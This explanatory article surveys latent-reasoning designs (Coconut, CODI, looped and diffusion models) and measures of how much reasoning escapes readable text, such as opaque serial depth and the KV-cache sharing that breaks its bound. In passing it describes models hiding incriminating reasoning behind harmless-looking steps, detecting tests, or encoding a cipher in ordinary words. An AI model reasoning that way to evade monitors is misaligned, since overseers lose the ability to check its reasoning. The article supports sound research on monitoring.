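# Keeping AI reasoning readable when it is not done in words: built-in checkpoints and their limits

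## What is reasoning without words, and what would a readable checkpoint in it be?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. When such a model works on a hard problem it usually writes out its steps before answering, and anyone with access can read them. Latent reasoning is the alternative: the model carries several steps of computation in its internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and writes down little besides the answer. This can be faster, and on some tasks more accurate, but it takes away the text in which developers look for errors and for signs that a model is about to do harm. A readable checkpoint is a point in the computation that designers build so that people can see what is there. (Engineers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a model's weights, which is an unrelated thing.)

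### Why models write their reasoning down

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the text. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It ordinarily yields one token, and the next pass starts from the longer text.

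A model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can carry out only so many steps in sequence, however much it does in parallel. The model can get past this limit by writing down an intermediate result. The next pass then starts from the first layer with that result in its input. This text is the model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, the chain of thought is the only way for information to get from a late layer back to an early one. Attention can carry a result to later positions in the text, but each time it does, the result also moves to a later layer. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

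When a model reasons in words, anything that takes more than one pass to work out is carried forward only as tokens. Later passes also read the hidden states kept in memory from earlier tokens, but the software could delete all of these states after every token and rebuild them from the text in a single pass, with the same result.

None of this guarantees that the tokens are intelligible. Korbak and colleagues allow that a model could use words with private meanings that nobody can decode. Written reasoning is still readable by default, because models first learn by imitating enormous quantities of human writing and mostly keep using words roughly as people do. But the text isn't a full record, since a model can write harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating part inside its forward passes.

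### Taking the words out

Latent reasoning is attractive because a token passes on very little information. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) holds 5,280 numbers at each position, but reduces them to one choice among 65,536 tokens at the end of a pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) adds that most tokens in a written chain only keep the prose fluent while a few need real planning, yet the model uses nearly the same computation on every one.

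Much later work builds on a design called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. A marker token after the question switches the model into latent mode. In this mode, the model runs a forward pass as usual, but instead of turning its last hidden state into a token, it feeds that state back in as the input for the next position. Each hidden state fed back this way is called a continuous thought. After a preset number of continuous thoughts, a closing marker switches the model back to language mode, and it writes its answer.

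A model does not learn to reason in continuous thoughts from questions and answers alone. When Hao and colleagues trained a model directly on the final format, it scored 14.4% on GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, slightly below the 16.5% scored by a model that answers with no reasoning. So they trained in stages. The model first learned from solutions with every step written in words. The researchers then replaced the first step with two continuous thoughts, and at the next stage they replaced the first two steps with four. After three such stages they removed the remaining text, leaving six continuous thoughts between the question and the answer.

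At every stage, the training signal comes only from the remaining text. Hao and colleagues stress that a continuous thought is trained to help predict what comes later, not to summarise the step it replaced. It therefore need not contain a sentence that someone could read.

Whether Coconut did better than written reasoning depended on the task. Starting from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8k, while a version that writes its steps scored 42.9%. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching a graph of made-up categories, Coconut scored 97.0% and the version that writes its steps scored 77.5%.

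*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) closes most of the gap on word problems by replacing the stages with a teacher. The same network acts as the teacher, which is given the worked solution in words and learns to write it, and as the student, which produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Training pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's across all layers, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". The idea is that the teacher's hidden state at that colon already contains what the written steps contributed, so a student that reaches the same state has absorbed the reasoning, even if it got there differently.

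With GPT-2 as the base, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8k, against 44.1% for written steps. Its score fell to 24.5% without the matching at the colon. It fell to 31.7% when Shen and colleagues left the last written step in the teacher's text, probably because the teacher could then copy the result without doing any reasoning worth imitating. On a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, the gap to written steps was wider (55.6% against 61.6%). As in Coconut, training supervises what the thoughts lead to, and the thoughts themselves can take any form that produces it.

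Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a compact formula that covers both designs:

$$h_t = F\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the embedded question, $e_{1:t}$ are the vectors fed back so far, $F$ is the transformer, and $h_t$ is the hidden state it produces at the last position. In Coconut, $g$ passes $h_t$ on unchanged, while in CODI it is a small two-layer network. An ordinary model fits the same formula if $g$ picks a token and looks up its embedding. That step turns a vector of thousands of numbers into a word that people can read.

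Looped transformers keep that step unchanged and lengthen the pass instead. The model of Geiping and colleagues has two layers that take the input in (the prelude), four that form a repeating block, and two that turn the final state into a token (the coda). The block starts from random noise and runs repeatedly, each time taking in its previous output and the embedded input. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varies at random during training so that users can later choose how many to run on a problem.

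A looped model still writes tokens and can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation between one token and the next. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer model that goes through its middle layers three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. It does eight layers' worth of processing and is no harder to monitor than a model with eight real layers. The worry is about large numbers of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every extra loop also adds delay and, in standard implementations, memory use.

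Two other families of models carry vectors from one step to the next. Recurrent memory transformers cut a long input into segments and pass a set of memory vectors from each segment to the next. Text diffusion models start with a canvas of random tokens and repeatedly revise all of it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google DeepMind model of this kind, which passes a vector for each position from one revision to the next alongside the draft text.

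### Bottlenecks and side readers

All of these designs have places where people could try to inspect the reasoning. What they can conclude depends on whether the readable content is everything that gets passed to later steps or only a description of what gets passed.

Ana buys four pens at £3 each and pays with a £20 note. Calculating her change, 20 − (3 × 4), takes two steps, and the model needs 12 from the first to get 8 in the second.

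Suppose the designers put a bottleneck between the multiplication and the subtraction. The multiplication step has to output something readable, here "12", and the system discards the rest of that step's internal state. The subtraction step receives only the question and "12", so a person can read everything it receives.

Now suppose that the multiplication step passes on its hidden state, as in Coconut, and a tool called a side reader copies that state and prints "12". The printout may well be correct, but it shows only one of the things that the state's hundreds or thousands of numbers might encode. The same vector could already contain the answer, 8, or a sign that the question looks like a test, and the subtraction step receives all of it whatever the tool prints. You can quickly tell that the tool is a side reader because breaking it doesn't change the model's answer.

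CODI is a real example. Shen and colleagues multiply each of its continuous thoughts by the model's vocabulary embeddings, as if the thought were about to become a token, and list the highest-scoring words. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. Among problems that CODI answered correctly, the top five words matched the reference intermediate result 97.1% of the time when there was one such result, and 75.0% when there were three.

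They then tried something close to making the reading a bottleneck. They trained GPT-2 to write out only the kind of content the projection shows, bare intermediate results such as "20, 7, 27", and then answer. It scored 34.0%, or 35.7% with the arithmetic operators included, compared with CODI's 43.7%. The difference could come partly from the training method, because this is a separately trained model and not CODI with its thoughts reduced to words. Still, the simplest explanation is that the continuous thoughts carry useful content that the projection misses.

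### What a checkpoint has to get right

A bottleneck is the stronger design, but calling a checkpoint a bottleneck is little evidence that it works. Any checkpoint has to be complete, its content has to mean what it seems to mean, and the model has to use it. A checkpoint can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the others.

Completeness requires that no information bypass the checkpoint. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) shows how easily this requirement can be broken. After each pass, the model samples an ordinary token, fuses that token's embedding with the top hidden state from the same pass, and feeds the combination back in. An observer sees normal text. In the pen problem, the text would show "12", but the next pass would receive "12" plus everything else in the vector. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, most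 of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accept that the tokens in such a model may be good natural language. They still count the long unread path through the parallel channel, which seems right because an observer can't judge from the quality of the text what passes through that channel.

The text in a checkpoint should carry only its stated meaning, so "12" should mean twelve pounds and nothing more. If a model learned to write "12" when confident and "twelve" when unsure, a reader would see the number but miss how confident the model was. Information carried outside the stated meaning is called leakage. In the extreme case, a developer could train a latent reasoning model to encode its hidden states as ordinary words and decode them on the next pass. Every token would come from the normal vocabulary and no information would bypass the text, but the text would be a cipher.

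Sheffield and colleagues rule this out with conditions on how the model came about, not on how its text looks:

- The outputs must start from pretraining on material that people can understand.
- Developers must not add outputs whose meaning did not come from that pretraining (apart from a few markers with an obvious function).
- They must not train or rebuild the model so that its tokens stand for some other kind of data.
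- They must not send training gradients back through the tokens as if these were adjustable numbers.

The conditions place strict limits on architecture but few on anything else, so ordinary reinforcement learning meets them even where it makes the text illegible in practice. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) suggest testing the content directly by showing someone only what is at the checkpoint and seeing whether they can answer questions about the model's reasoning. They concede that nobody has a precise definition of "interpretable" and that deciding what qualifies will involve judgement.

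Later steps must also use the value a checkpoint shows, a requirement that is easy to forget. The checkpoint in the pen problem could show a true and correctly labelled "12" while the subtraction step ignores it and works out 3 × 4 again from the question. This can happen even with a bottleneck, because the subtraction step still has access to the question. We can test for this by replacing 12 with 15 and seeing whether the answer becomes 5.

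Aswal and colleagues found that real continuous thoughts can be idle in this way. They retrained Coconut on GPT-2 and then removed all its thoughts at test time. Accuracy on word problems fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, but on the ProsQA puzzles it only went from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model could do without the thoughts there. Yet the thoughts had looked most like an explanation on ProsQA, where Hao and colleagues reported that early thoughts seem to keep several branches of the search open and later ones narrow to the right branch. A control model with the same staged training, but fixed learned tokens in place of the fed-back hidden states, showed the same pattern.

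A checkpoint that met all three conditions would still be only a snapshot. A reader who sees "12" can't tell whether the model multiplied, added four threes or recalled the product from memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this point about readable states in general. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means understanding the snapshots, from algorithmic transparency, which means being able to reconstruct the process that connects them. Chains of thought often provide some of both because they imitate people explaining their work, which a list of intermediate values does not do.

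### Why the matter became practical in 2026

Coconut and CODI were demonstrations on small models, so how to keep such systems readable was at first a mostly hypothetical question. By 2026 the designs were moving closer to general use. A leading laboratory released DiffusionGemma publicly. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* matched an ordinary transformer trained on substantially more data, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. Open looped models also became good enough at reasoning to study, though few were suitable. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) set out to test whether more loops make written reasoning less informative, and at the time only one open family, Ouro, had both strong reasoning and an adjustable number of loops.

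The subject drew public attention in September, when the press reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in its Astra model. Hashim (2026) explains the report in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* As of November, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no developer had confirmed deploying a frontier model that reasons in continuous states and bypasses text, but the cost savings and capability gains give companies a reason to try. That same month, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve what models can do without writing any steps, and that they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

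## How much reasoning fits between two readable points?

A model can do a good deal of work between one readable checkpoint and the next. In an ordinary model, that unread stretch is a single forward pass. Counting layers is an imprecise way to measure it, because a normalisation step might count as its own layer or as part of another, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore borrowed a measure from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable point.

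### Counting the steps that have to happen in order

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a neural network as a circuit, which is a diagram of simple operations (gates) joined by wires that each carry one number. They allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function that is smooth in pieces (strictly, piecewise analytic) to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can run at the same time, so a circuit with billions of gates may still be shallow.

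Depth therefore captures the limit on sequential steps that leads models to write their reasoning down. Complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that computers can solve in reasonable time, such as planning a series of choices under uncertainty. A model with limited depth should struggle to do much of this planning in a single pass.

Many different circuits compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth by the shallowest one:

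$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ of size poly}(S)} \;\; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $S$ is the number of parameters in the network, and "poly" means that the circuit's size may grow only as a fixed power of $S$. This limit rules out replacing the network with a lookup table that lists the right output for every possible input. Such a table can be shallow, but it is exponentially large.

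To measure *opaque* serial depth, the analyst draws the whole run as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each token the model writes, and marks some nodes as readable. Each readable node is a function of earlier readable nodes. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest of these functions.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's code describes one. The search algorithm starts at each readable node and works backwards through the operations that feed it. At every operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest depth among its inputs, and it stops following a branch when it reaches another readable node. Because a gate takes at most two numbers, the circuit sums $n$ numbers by adding them in pairs, then adding the results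 in pairs, and so on, which takes $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyze a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 level) and applies the ReLU (1 level), which makes 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at once (1), adds the four products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
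- The output unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, and the network's true depth is only 1. The whole network is a function of a single number, made of straight-line pieces, and the rules allow any such function as one gate. Real models take in far too many numbers to be reduced this way, but nobody knows how much shallower they are than their bounds.

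### The figures for real models

The same calculation works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest, with a billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each layer has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the entire text. Each has a depth of $151 + 2\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 181 at the maximum of 32,768. The steps before the first layer and after the last add 48. The total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

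| Model | Layers | Bound for a text of $T$ tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the text length adds only 20 levels to the largest model's 11,662. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes such bounds in seconds from a model's code. Its figures are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand, because the program misses shortcuts such as folding one extra addition into a sum the circuit already computes.

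Other architectures differ mainly in what the depth grows with. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the hidden state, $T$ the number of tokens in the text and $K$ the number of continuous thoughts.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Continuous thought, if unreadable | $L \cdot K(\log T + \log D)$ |
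| Opaque memory kept between queries | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In each layer, a recurrent network passes a state from one token to the next. A path through the network can move up a layer or along to the next token, but never back down, so its maximum length grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Coconut feeds the last hidden state back into the first layer, so each continuous thought adds a full forward pass, and the maximum length grows with the number of layers times the number of thoughts. With an opaque memory, the model can fetch a stored vector, work on it and store the result for later, and the architecture sets no limit on how many times this can repeat.

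### Which states count as readable

All of these figures depend on which nodes the analyst marks. One test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest is whether a state has a natural-language prior, which it does if training directly optimised it to imitate human writing or to look good to human judges. Such training tends to keep a model's words close to their ordinary meanings, but the effect weakens as training adds other incentives, such as rewards for solving hard problems.

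They rank six kinds of state on this basis. The written reasoning of a model trained only on imitation and human feedback comes first. The intermediate drafts of a text diffusion model come second, and the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on difficult tasks comes third. Mixtures of tokens, where the model receives a weighted average of several tokens' embeddings instead of a single token's embedding, come fourth. Continuous thoughts come fifth, and ordinary hidden states come last because nothing in training pushes them towards language.

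A ranking doesn't set a cutoff, so Sheffield and colleagues set one using the conditions described earlier on how developers build and train a model. They call a node that meets these conditions natural-language-rooted. NLS depth is the length of the longest path between such nodes. An analyst can calculate it before training begins from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings for use.

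The rule counts code, images and audio as understandable, along with another model's garbled reasoning if the new model learns from it. One proposed technique, called abstract chain of thought, gives a model extra tokens that have no assigned meaning. These tokens are the wrong kind of output to count as understandable, even though an observer could write down every one, so a thousand in a row count as a thousand unread passes.

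The two groups disagree about whether mixtures of tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count them as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never received an average of several words' embeddings in pretraining, and such an average has no clear counterpart in language. If a model reasons through 1,000 mixtures, counting them as readable gives the depth of one forward pass, while counting them as unreadable gives a thousand times that. Counting them as unreadable seems the safer default for a measure meant to warn of trouble, although it will also flag models in which one word nearly always dominates the mixture.

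### Working out NLS depth

Sheffield and colleagues also change the gates. Theirs can compute any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit may contain up to $10^{26}$ of them. A model's weights are constants, so they can sit inside the gates. Multiplying two numbers by their weights, adding the products and applying a ReLU takes three levels under the older rules but only one here. For a standard transformer the result is roughly

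$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the hidden state, $S$ is now the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets $\lceil\,\rceil$ mean rounding up. Each logarithm stands for a large sum somewhere in the layer. The $\log_2 S$ term, for example, comes from attention, which adds up contributions from every earlier token. The 17 includes two assumptions about typical models. Attention usually works on slices of about 128 numbers, which costs 7 levels, and the inner part of each layer is usually four times as wide as the hidden state, which costs 2 more. The remaining 8 levels are small fixed costs.

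For a model with 60 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the last two figures are 12 and 17. Each layer therefore adds 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 levels, and the model has an NLS depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920. Looping the whole stack twice before each token doubles the depth to 9,840. If the model instead reasons through 1,000 continuous thoughts, the depth is 1,000 × 4,920, or about 4.9 million.

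Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that has an NLS depth above 17,000. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active at once. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they estimate that depth will rise about 22% a year and double every three to four years. On that trend, a second loop increases depth as much as about three and a half years of ordinary scaling, and a thousand continuous thoughts increase it as much as more than thirty years of scaling.

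The absolute numbers mean much less than these ratios. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues' detailed count gives 1,954, while the older rules give 4,490. (The short formula gives 1,976, a good approximation of the detailed count.) Most of the levels are additions inside large sums, so 4,920 levels do not amount to 4,920 steps of thought. Sheffield and colleagues therefore advise developers with secret architectures to report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

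### Models that carry a state along the text

Some models replace part of their attention with a running state that they update at every token. Mamba and the DeltaNet family are the main examples. Sheffield and colleagues class these models as only moderately deeper than transformers, unlike the recurrent networks in the table above, whose depth grows in step with the text. The updates are linear in the running state, so a program can merge them before the state they will act on has been computed. It can combine the updates for the first and second tokens while it combines those for the third and fourth, then merge the results in pairs. Mamba's extra depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The extra depth of DeltaNets grows somewhat faster, as a power of that logarithm. Kimi-K3, an open model that uses a DeltaNet design, has significantly more depth per layer than standard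 transformers, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning.

No exact shortcut of this kind is known for a *Full-bandwidth transformer*, because the state goes through an entire nonlinear network between one token and the next. The input at each position is

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous token's top hidden state, $e_t$ is the embedding of the token that the model just wrote, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The content of the input thus comes from the hidden state, and the readable token only sets how much of each entry gets through. Sheffield and colleagues count a full pass for every token, so a 1,000-token answer from the 60-layer model would have a depth of 4.9 million, the same as for 1,000 continuous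 thoughts.

*Full-bandwidth transformer* states that its design adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text. This refers to the total number of sequential steps, which is on the order of $T \times L$ for any model that writes $T$ tokens with $L$ layers. In an ordinary model, the tokens divide those steps into $T$ short pieces, each of which starts from something readable. Feedback adds a second path that runs through the steps without passing through the tokens.

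The benefit so far is modest. A billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions scored 64.5% on GSM8k with feedback off and 67.9% with it on, using the same weights both times. Before that tuning, the models often wrote shorter solutions when feedback was on, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved out of the text. This effect was weaker after tuning, and the developers suspect this is because the tuning examples had their reasoning fully written out.

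This model probably uses very little of the depth its architecture permits. The developers trained it with at most three passes of feedback, so no training signal travelled back through more than two tokens. They also tried to rebuild the model's internal states from its finished text, using answers that averaged 420 tokens. Three parallel passes over the whole text recovered the states to within about 1%, and the rebuilt states gave the same most likely next token as the originals 99.88% of the time. Three passes over readable tokens form a circuit only three forward passes deep. The definition of NLS depth tolerates differences that don't materially change a model's outputs, so this model's depth is arguably three or four passes rather than 420. The test covered only four answers to maths problems, and longer training through the feedback path might teach a model to use much more of the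 permitted depth. Even so, an architecture can permit a hundred times more depth than the trained model uses.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) widen the path further in *Attention Latent Feedback* by letting every part of every layer read the outputs of the same and deeper parts at the previous token. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%, for about 1% more computation per token. In both models they tested, the best single layer to feed back was a deep intermediate one, not the last. They attribute this to the last layer specialising in predicting the next token, which the model is about to receive anyway. If they are right, designers seeking better performance will tend to feed back states that are further from words than the last layer's.

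### The cache, and how sharing it breaks the bound

Ordinary transformers also carry vectors from one token to the next. For each token and each layer, the software stores two vectors, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. When the model processes a later token, attention compares that token with the stored keys to determine which earlier positions matter, then draws on their values. The depth stays bounded even though a great deal of information bypasses the text in this way.

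The chain of reasoning between two readable points stays bounded because, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out, attention moves a result to a later layer whenever it carries it to a later token. A cached state can feed only the layers above the one that produced it. *Full-bandwidth transformer* calls such states "depth-frozen". In a 60-layer model, a chain of dependent steps can pass from token to token through the cache, but each move uses up a layer, so the chain reaches the top after 60 moves.

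Looped transformers keep this property if every loop has its own cache, so that the third loop at a new token sees only what the third loop stored at earlier tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relies on this when it argues that looping leaves hidden depth bounded, because the recurrence runs through the layers and not along the text. But separate caches for ten loops take ten times the memory of a single cache, which gives engineers a reason to share one cache across loops.

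*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) points out that sharing can pass a later loop's result to the first loop of the next token. The example is Huginn, the looped model with a prelude and a coda described earlier, which can run with a fixed number of cache slots that its loops use in rotation. With ten loops and five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads that slot and finds the previous token's sixth-loop result. The model works on this result for five more loops and overwrites the slot again, and the first loop of the following token reads what it stored.

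Each token now adds about five loops to a chain that never passes through the text. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain reaches about 5,000 loops in sequence, although no single token gets more than ten. The model still has to write tokens to run more loops, but those tokens could be filler. Sheffield and colleagues accept this argument and classify looped models with shared caches as models whose depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

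Huginn can switch to shared slots without retraining and with no loss of quality on a chat benchmark. The same weights can therefore have bounded or unbounded depth depending on how someone runs them, and you can't tell which from a description of the layers and loops alone. But Huginn never trained with sharing switched on, so it had no chance to learn to send useful information down the longer path. The worrying case is a model that trains with sharing from the start, because it would have that chance.

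Baert raised the point because of OpenAI's Astra. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had said that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Baert objects that Pachocki didn't specify whether he meant the depth per token or over a whole response, and didn't describe the cache. One commenter replied that if OpenAI were sharing caches across loops, its statements would come close to lying. Baert has no direct evidence that OpenAI is sharing caches this way.

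Baert tested models on long mental arithmetic. The model sees a list of instructions such as "b = b − d" and "d = a + 1" and has to give the final value of one variable without writing any steps. Baert measured how long the list could get before a model succeeded only half the time. Astra managed lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model and seven times as long as GPT-4. Baert then noticed that Astra could sometimes guess the result by statistical tricks without doing every step, and wrote new versions using only operations that defeat the obvious tricks. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

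If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone doesn't explain a sevenfold difference. Perhaps better training lets Astra do more with each layer, or perhaps the stated figure leaves out a path through the cache. The test can't separate these explanations, but it does show that two models with similar reported depths can differ greatly in how much they can work out unseen. A depth figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit on a model's unseen reasoning than as a prediction of it.

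### How far to trust the figures

Counting a state as readable can change the depth figure more than any feature of the model does. Engels and colleagues put DiffusionGemma's depth at up to 608,016 if the vectors it passes between revisions are unreadable, and at 23,571 if they are readable.

Comparisons between models also need care, because every figure is an upper bound and some bounds are looser than others. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts designs, in which each layer contains many parallel subnetworks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them, probably make models shallower. Their program gave 4,096 for a mixture model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has no experts. But the mixture model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and its maximum text length. The difference in layers matters much more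 than the difference in length, because shortening the text to 512 tokens lowers the result of Gemma's formula only from 8,754 to 8,626. Gemma 3 also has extra normalisation steps that account for about 50 of the 179 levels in a typical layer, and a plainer model may do without them.

Later figures seem to show the opposite. For the Gemma 4 family, Engels and colleagues report a depth of 21,235 for a mixture model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary one with 31 billion. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card lists 30 layers for the mixture model and 60 for the ordinary one, which would make each mixture layer three times as deep. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues explain that the software sorts tokens by expert to process them in batches, then puts them back in order. The program counts the sort as depth, although the sort is only there for speed and adds nothing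 to the model's reasoning. At the ordinary model's 229 levels per layer, the mixture model's 30 layers would come to about 6,900. The mixture model is therefore probably shallower, because it has half as many layers. Neither comparison shows that experts as such make a model shallower or deeper.

NLS depth has a similar weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores far higher than comparable models because each of its 61 layers twice runs a normalisation routine that is 100 levels deep, which adds 12,200 levels in total. The routine works on 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so no hidden reasoning could take place in it. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and would make an exception for such cases. They would like a future version to give less weight to long chains with very little computation.

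The decision to count text as readable even if reinforcement learning garbles it matters more for oversight. Sheffield and colleagues chose this partly so that developers can know the figure before they train. They also worry that requiring legible text would encourage companies to train models to write clean-looking text, which could make the text less honest.

Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A thousand agents that exchange vectors directly could do a thousand times the hidden computation of one agent over the same period, with roughly the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the most computation that any group of models performs together with no readable text between them.

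## Can everything passed between steps be forced into words?

The simplest readable checkpoint lets only words through. An ordinary model already has one at the end of every forward pass, because software could rebuild everything the model keeps in memory from the text alone. A latent reasoning model has no such checkpoint, so its designers have to add the restriction and test what the model loses. Engels and colleagues tested this restriction on DiffusionGemma, the model whose depth estimate depends heavily on whether its internal vectors count as readable.

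### How DiffusionGemma writes

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company retrained a Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time, to work on a block of 256 tokens at once, called the canvas. The canvas starts as tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the model refines it in a series of denoising steps. At each step, the model reads the prompt and the whole canvas, then computes a probability for every possible token at every position. Attention runs in both directions inside the canvas, so a guess near the end can influence a word near the start.

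The software then draws a token for each position and ranks the positions by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. It keeps the drawn tokens, starting with the most certain, until a small allowance runs out. Every other position gets a new random token. A position that keeps its token at one step can lose it at the next. The loop stops when the model's confidence is high across the canvas and its top choices have stopped changing, or after 48 steps. On average it takes about 12.

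Refilling the uncertain positions with random tokens would wipe out whatever the model had tentatively worked out about them. DiffusionGemma therefore also passes a self-conditioning vector for each position from one step to the next. Together these vectors form a matrix:

$$S^t = \text{softmax}(\hat{\ell}^{\,t})\, W_E$$

Here $\hat{\ell}^{\,t}$ holds the model's sharpened scores for every token at step $t$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and $W_E$ is the table of token embeddings. Each vector is an average of the embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. If the model assigned 70% probability to Ana's change being "8" and 30% to it being "12", the vector would be 0.7 times the embedding of "8" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "12". At the next step, a small network transforms this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token now in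 that position.

When DiffusionGemma finishes a canvas, the software runs the text through the model as ordinary input and starts a new canvas with the self-conditioning vectors set to zero. Only text passes from one canvas to the next, so the model has a complete word bottleneck every 256 tokens. What happens inside a canvas remains an open question.

People would accept this arrangement for its speed. Google DeepMind measured DiffusionGemma at 1,479 tokens per second, against 303 for the original Gemma 4 model with its own speed-ups switched on. But DiffusionGemma is less accurate on hard problems. It scored 69.1% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the original scored 88.3%. DiffusionGemma can also generate one token at a time with the same weights, and it scored 84.2% in that mode.

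### Cutting the vectors down to a few words

An average over 262,000 embeddings could in principle hold much more information than its few most likely tokens convey. To test whether the model needs that extra information, Engels and colleagues kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every step and position and set all the others to one shared value, which erases any information in the differences among those others. Keeping the eight most likely tokens was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and so was keeping only tokens with a probability above 0.03.

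If the tokens that survive are readable, the longest unread stretch is one denoising step instead of 48. The model's depth then falls from 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model to 1.1 times. (The larger figure assumes that the loop runs for all 48 steps. At the usual 12 to 16 steps it would be about a third as large.)

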